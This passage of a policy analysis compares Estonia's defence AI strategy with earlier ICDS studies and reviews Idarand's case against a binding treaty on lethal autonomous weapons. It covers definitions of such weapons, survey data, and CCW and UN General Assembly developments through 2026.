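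The table compares both documents with the concerns and advice in the 2021 and 2023 studies. The point about education comes from 2023, and most of the others from 2021.

| Issue | The studies | Strategy, March 2025 | Letter, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A formal process should replace personal contacts | The forces will consider a chief innovation or digitalisation officer with a budget and a unit | The new Force Transformation Command takes part for Estonia |
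| Military need | Start from operational problems and experiment in the field | Establish how AI would improve fighting power before choosing applications | Identify focus areas, then run pilots |
| Education | Train soldiers better and make more use of conscription and reserve training | New curricula and postgraduate degrees | Joint training |
| Allies | Stay able to fight beside allies that use AI | Common data standards; closest work with the Nordic and Baltic states, the UK and the US | Systems that work across borders and do not depend on one vendor |
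| Industry | The army should be a first customer, but only for things it needs | Joint development and testing, with no promise to buy | NestAI signs; other companies may join later |
| Money | Avoid large, risky programmes | 30–50% of the annual research and development budget in the national defence plan | None |

The agreement is closest on leadership and education. The clearest gap is that the strategy does not mention conscripts or reservists, although they would make up most of a wartime army and had already built KOLT. The ministry looks instead to universities, companies and other civilian institutions for people with the right skills.

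The ministry knew of the 2023 study. The strategy names Jermalavičius, links to his text and calls it a detailed overview, though it gets the centre's name slightly wrong. It also cites a second study, by Wolfgang Koch and Jörg Vollmer of Germany's Fraunhofer institute, and credits both studies with the view that Estonia needs a systematic and coordinated approach. ICDS gave a preview of the strategy at a 2024 conference event, *The Very Long Game*, which Jermalavičius moderated. One of the speakers was Mikk Raud, deputy director of the ministry's innovation department, and someone of the same name wrote the 2018 study.

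None of this proves that the study shaped the strategy. The ministry wrote the strategy with the armed forces, the foreign intelligence service and several other bodies, and ICDS is not on its list of participants. NATO's AI strategy and those of larger allies included similar proposals. The ministry would probably have wanted better training and someone in charge even without the study.

The promise of money is hard to judge without knowing the total research budget. In 2019, 30–50% of Estonia's research budget would have been between €0.9 million and €1.6 million, though the budget has presumably grown since then with defence spending. The strategy also accepts that more weapons and ammunition are the main priority. It cites the ministry's separate development plan for 2025–28, which allocates €1.55 billion of a €5.3 billion budget to ammunition. The conflict Jermalavičius describes between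 present and future needs therefore remains, and present needs still get most of the money. Outsiders will also struggle to follow progress because the implementation plan is not public.

One of the ideas has become an institution, the Force Transformation Command. Shortly before he took it over, Major Ivo Peets argued that missing an urgent opportunity had become a greater risk than a failed project, according to Tehnopol's *Estonia's defence edge*. His view is the opposite of the caution Jermalavičius described, but his job is to speed up adoption, and the brigades may not share his view.

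The Estonian forces have since also sought private investors. In September 2026 they signed a three-year agreement with Archangel, a defence investment fund unrelated to the Russian volunteer group Project Archangel. Singsit (2026) reported in *Estonian military, Archangel sign three-year defence pact* that the fund is to connect the forces with investors, and with firms in Estonia and neighbouring countries whose technology could meet their needs. The agreement addresses the weakness Jermalavičius and Hurt considered most basic, provided the army can now say what it requires. Neither this agreement nor the letter with Finland has yet produced a system that Estonian soldiers are known to use.

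### ICDS since 2025 on EU money, procurement and drones

More recent ICDS work is less about AI itself and more about how equipment is bought. In *Integration of the European Capability Process in Member States' Administration*, a paper for the ARES Group, Lawrence (2026), the head of ICDS's defence programme, writes that the ministry for years saw the defence industry mainly as an exporter. Larger budgets and the performance of Estonian products in Ukraine have persuaded it to look to local companies for Estonia's own needs, because they can keep supplying in a war and respond quickly to new tactics.

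The official targets do not yet reflect this. The ministry wants the industry to sell €2 billion a year by 2030, including €1.4 billion (70%) in exports.

Estonian companies and institutions have been very successful in the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development. They take part in 53 of the 224 projects selected from the 2021–24 calls, almost a quarter, and lead seven. Milrem leads a follow-up to its earlier unmanned ground vehicle project. The ministry estimates that each euro it adds to such projects brings the industry about six euros. That is a good return for companies, but the estimate doesn't measure how much equipment soldiers receive.

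Lawrence also finds that Estonia identifies a need in its national plan first, then looks for partners if they would make the purchase cheaper or faster, and only then considers what EU tools could add. It applied for €2.3 billion from SAFE, the EU's new scheme for financing arms purchases, without changing its existing plans. Jermalavičius and Hurt wanted this discipline, which is easier to keep when buying finished weapons than when a grant is available to develop new technology.

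Siim Alatalu wrote for ICDS in March 2025 about another EU law, the NIS2 directive, which requires companies and public bodies in important sectors to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. In his title, he calls the directive "a business opportunity for the defence sector", which is more hopeful than Estonian officials were about EU rules on AI in 2021.

Drones and slow procurement were prominent topics at the centre's annual Baltic defence conference in 2025. According to ICDS's *ABCD 2025 Summary* (2025), speakers complained that Europe's arms industry still favoured expensive high-end systems when the war required "affordable mass", such as drones, defences against drones and simple precision weapons. The summary notes that not all participants shared the views it records. Allik and colleagues had recommended four years earlier that Estonia acquire cheap weapons in large numbers.

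Another panel heard that electronic warfare now easily neutralises drones that people once considered decisive. Both points can be true, but a country that buys thousands of drones in one order may find them useless a year later. It would do better to pay for steady production and frequent design changes.

Participants in the same panel blamed bureaucracy and a fear of failure for Europe's slow innovation. They wanted governments to behave more like venture capitalists and fund many risky projects in the hope that a few would succeed. This is compatible with the 2021 advice against risky programmes, because Jermalavičius and Hurt objected to large programmes, where one failure could use up most of the budget. Estonia can afford to lose several €200,000 grants, as long as the army buys the products that work.

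## Whether autonomous weapons need a new treaty

Estonia's robotics companies have a stake in any new rules on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Idarand argued in 2023 that a binding treaty was politically unrealistic, unnecessary and technically difficult. He wanted states to rely on existing law, voluntary rules and the standards that NATO and the EU set for their own members. Estonia had taken much the same position in the UN talks since 2017.

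### Which weapons count as autonomous

Idarand discusses four definitions, which differ widely when applied to two kinds of weapon that armed forces already use. One is a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The other is a loitering munition that circles until its sensors detect a radar and then dives on it.

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Missile-defence gun | Radar-hunting munition |
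|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2012 | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it | Covered | Covered |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 2021 | After a person activates it, sensor data that match a general target profile trigger the strike | Covered | Covered |
| China, 2018 | It is lethal, has no human control during the whole task, strikes indiscriminately, and learns and expands its functions by itself | Not covered | Not covered |
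| UK Ministry of Defence, 2017 | It understands the intent behind an order and chooses its own course of action | Not covered | Not covered |

The gun does not meet the Chinese definition because a person can intervene. The munition may be beyond human control after launch, but it does not meet the definition either, because it follows a fixed profile and does not learn. Idarand pointed out that weapons with indiscriminate effects are already illegal, so the ban China said it would support would add nothing to the law and would not cover any other autonomous weapons. He set the British definition aside because no weapon in the foreseeable future would meet it.

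The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) define autonomous weapons in very similar ways. Yet the United States opposes a new treaty and the ICRC wants one, so the dispute can't be mainly about definitions.

Estonia expected any definition that lists technical features to go out of date. It preferred to ask which functions people hand over to a machine and how well they supervise it, and it cared most about the functions of selecting and engaging targets. A robot that a soldier steers into position and then leaves to pick targets would raise many more concerns than one that only drives itself. Estonia also wanted to consider human control throughout a weapon's life, from design to disposal.

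In 2021 Estonia proposed to include AI that only supplies information about targets. The proposal fits poorly with Estonia's view that autonomy in data processing matters less, but it addresses a real problem, since a person may approve every strike while software has in effect chosen the targets. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) lists Israel's AI-assisted Lavender system, which helped identify suspected Hamas members, among the disputed cases.

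Estonia (2019) told the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that humans must keep ultimate control over the use of force. But it regarded this control as a practical way to comply with the law, not as a separate legal rule. On this view, a weapon that could comply with the law with very little human control would not break any rule. Supporters of a treaty want human control to be an obligation in itself.

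### The case against a treaty, and the replies

**Existing law already applies.** International humanitarian law covers all weapons, and the eleven guiding principles of the UN Group of Governmental Experts confirm that it covers lethal autonomous weapons systems. Estonia compared these systems with cyber operations, which did not exist when states wrote the law's rules but which the law can still guide.

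Treaty supporters accept that the law applies but doubt that it is specific enough. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the GGE, told Reuters that some states see a gap in accountability because IHL places duties on states and people, not on machines (ThePrint, March 2026). If a drone mistakes a bus for an army lorry, a court may find that neither the commander nor the programmer broke the law. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limiting the rest. In August 2026 it published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain (ICRC, 2026).

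Idarand partly concedes the point by supporting a British proposal for a document explaining how IHL applies to LAWS, similar to the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations. If states need such guidance, they still have to decide whether it should be binding.

**States have not agreed on what to ban.** Idarand thought they should define lethal autonomous weapons first, and knew of no weapon they had banned in advance without agreeing that it existed. Creutz points out that states used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to pre-emptively ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. The precedent is imperfect because a blinding laser is much easier to describe than autonomy, but it shows that states can use the CCW to ban a weapon before it becomes common.

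The lack of a definition is also a smaller obstacle than it was in 2023. HLS PILAC's *A compilation of materials apparently reflective of states' views*, from Harvard Law School, notes that no treaty on armed conflict defines an autonomous weapon. But the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a possible instrument, describes such weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This is close to the American and Red Cross wording. Agreement on this description remains provisional until states accept the whole text.

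Idarand's best argument is that nobody could verify compliance. The same drone may attack under remote control one day and by itself the next, and an investigator would struggle to tell which had happened. Wreckage sometimes helps, as with the Russian V2U drones that had no communication equipment, but a state could easily leave an unused radio in place.

But voluntary rules have the same problem, so the argument gives no reason to prefer them. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to restore a deleted requirement that the effects of LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Its aim was human control, but traceable decisions would also make violations easier to prove, at least where a state opened its records.

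**A new treaty would bind democracies more tightly than their rivals.** Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its employees protested, and Idarand feared that similar pressure would weaken democratic states while Russia and China carried on. In a 2019 poll he cites, 43% of Europeans and 47% of North Americans thought AI could be harmful, compared with 9% of people in China. Estonia takes this kind of imbalance seriously, and in December 2025 it left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined.

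But the standards Idarand prefers are open to the same objection, because NATO and EU rules don't bind Russia at all, whereas a treaty might at least put some pressure on it. Democratic governments can also resist pressure from companies. Creutz describes how the Pentagon ended its cooperation with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for fully autonomous weapons. Small states have their own reasons to want limits. A 2025 General Assembly resolution, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), warns of an arms race, escalation and these weapons reaching non-state groups.

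Idarand mostly argues against a ban, while many governments now want a narrower "two-tier" approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the others. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that the debate falsely appears to be a simple choice for or against a treaty. The summary of Idarand's paper on the ICDS website encourages that impression by warning that public perceptions and new rules, possibly including a ban, "could cripple Estonia's defence industry". Yet the paper reports that no Estonian military robotics company was developing a weapon that would qualify as a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). Any damage would more likely come indirectly, through nervous investors or lost research partners.

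### What Idarand proposed instead

Idarand's main legal alternative is the weapon review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty therefore applies to Estonia's foreign purchases as well. Idarand admits that reviews have no common international standard and may cost more than some countries can afford, and he wants states to cooperate on them.

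Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign that unites hundreds of organisations behind a treaty, responded to this kind of proposal at the GGE in March 2026. It objected to wording in the rolling text that presented the measures around weapons reviews as additions to states' legal obligations, because reviews are already a legal duty. Better reviews would be useful with or without a treaty, but they would have to be repeated for software that changes after purchase, and each government would still judge its own weapons.

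His recommendations were:

- **The GGE** should approve guidelines on how to apply IHL to LAWS. He thought this could be its next tangible result.
- **NATO** should put its six principles of responsible AI use into practice: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. The test centres of DIANA, its innovation accelerator, could check whether new systems follow them.
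- **The EU** should listen to experts in military robotics and avoid overregulation.
- **Estonia** and its industry should explain to the public how they control the risks and why technology decides battles. Companies should adopt codes of conduct and involve engineers as well as lawyers.

A DIANA test centre could measure how often a drone confuses a tractor with a tank, but it could not determine whether a particular attack would be proportionate, which depends on who is nearby and what the attacker hopes to gain. National governments also decide which weapons to field, so a bad test result would block a weapon only if they had agreed to be bound by it.

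Idarand cites Milrem Robotics as an example of a responsible company. Its ethics policy requires "meaningful human control" over all its robots and forbids developing any system that can fire without it. The Dutch peace organisation PAX ranked Milrem as highly responsible in a 2019 survey of fifty arms companies. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and Milrem has changed owners since the survey.

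The European Defence Fund cannot fund lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of target and the decision to strike. Idarand objects that "meaningful human control" is too vague. But it is inconsistent to reject the phrase as too vague for an EU funding rule and accept it as a company's promise. The funding rule at least has consequences, because Estonian companies depend heavily on the fund for joint research.

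### What the public thinks

The Estonian Military Academy surveyed public attitudes for the EU-funded project on unmanned ground vehicles that Milrem led. It completed the study in January 2022 but did not publish the data. Idarand gives neither the sample size nor the exact questions, so readers have to rely on his account:

- 89% found it unacceptable to delegate life-and-death decisions to autonomous weapons.
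- 85% did not trust machines to tell civilians from combatants.
- 83% thought machines needed human supervision before people could trust them.
- 60% would accept armed ground robots under strict rules, and 20% wanted to ban them.
- 77% did not believe that governments would agree on the issue.

Idarand concludes that Estonians are pragmatic about technology. The answers on ground robots support this, as does the finding that 87% saw new technology as having a positive effect, although 62% thought AI could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons. But a human operator may fire every shot from an armed ground robot, so low support for banning such robots is little evidence of how people view weapons that pick their own targets, which most respondents rejected. Someone who gave the majority answer to every question could easily support a treaty that requires human control. The 77% predicted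 failure, but that doesn't mean they opposed an agreement.

He makes a more serious mistake about international opinion, presenting majority opposition to LAWS as a minority view. He writes that the polling company Ipsos found opposition among "almost half" of 19,000 respondents in 28 countries, but the Ipsos headline in his footnote gives 61% across 26 countries. His figures for individual countries also point to a majority, with 78% opposed in Turkey and more than half in Russia, the United States and China.

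Idarand is more convincing when he warns that a question's wording affects survey answers. People react differently to "killer robots" than to weapons that protect friendly troops, and opposition falls if the question mentions that an enemy is building such weapons. The same caution applies to the Estonian survey.

### What has happened since 2023

Idarand feared that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, might extend to military uses. This fear proved mostly wrong, because the final act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a dual-use system to civilian customers as well must still comply.

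His suggestion for NATO had more success. The alliance's revised AI strategy of July 2024 kept the six principles and called for an alliance-wide system of testing and verification that would use DIANA's test centres. NATO may well have reached this idea without him.

The United States reissued its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a month before Idarand's paper, which cites only the 2012 version. The definition barely changed. A more important problem is that he quotes a 2012 rule as if it barred human-supervised weapons from selecting people as targets. That limit applied only to defensive weapons exempt from a special review by senior officials. Other autonomous weapons had to pass the review, and the 2023 version keeps this arrangement.

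Idarand's central prediction, that the CCW would not soon agree on binding rules, has so far been right. The GGE met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, its task was to agree by consensus on the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The Review Conference followed in November. A Russian dispute over observers' rights disrupted its opening, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). On 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act in a statement titled *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

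The 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Ziegler (2026) called the result minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. On 20 November, the parties decided that the GGE would continue drafting until 2028 and left it to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

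Support for a treaty has grown all the same. Idarand counted 30 states that wanted a ban. *The Political Landscape* (2025) cites a count of 129 states in favour of some binding instrument, which is a looser demand than a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower count, taken midway through the Review Conference. Idarand also expected that frustrated states might leave the CCW, as they had done to ban landmines and cluster munitions. They have taken the issue to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, but in its 2025 resolution the Assembly still asked the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument. The resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

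American policy is moving the other way. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems, but in December 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing a separate resolution on military AI, the United Nations reported.

Estonia has stayed close to the position Idarand described. It abstained, along with Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, when the UN General Assembly voted on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Fear of Russia is probably part of the reason, but Finland, whose border with Russia is much longer than Estonia's, voted in favour.

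Finland wrote a joint paper with Estonia for the GGE in 2018. By November 2025, Finland was one of 42 CCW parties that called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, in a paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted for the group. France and Germany also signed, but Estonia did not. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Idarand's paper. Finland's choice is perhaps the best answer to it, because Finland faces the same neighbour and still considers negotiations worthwhile.
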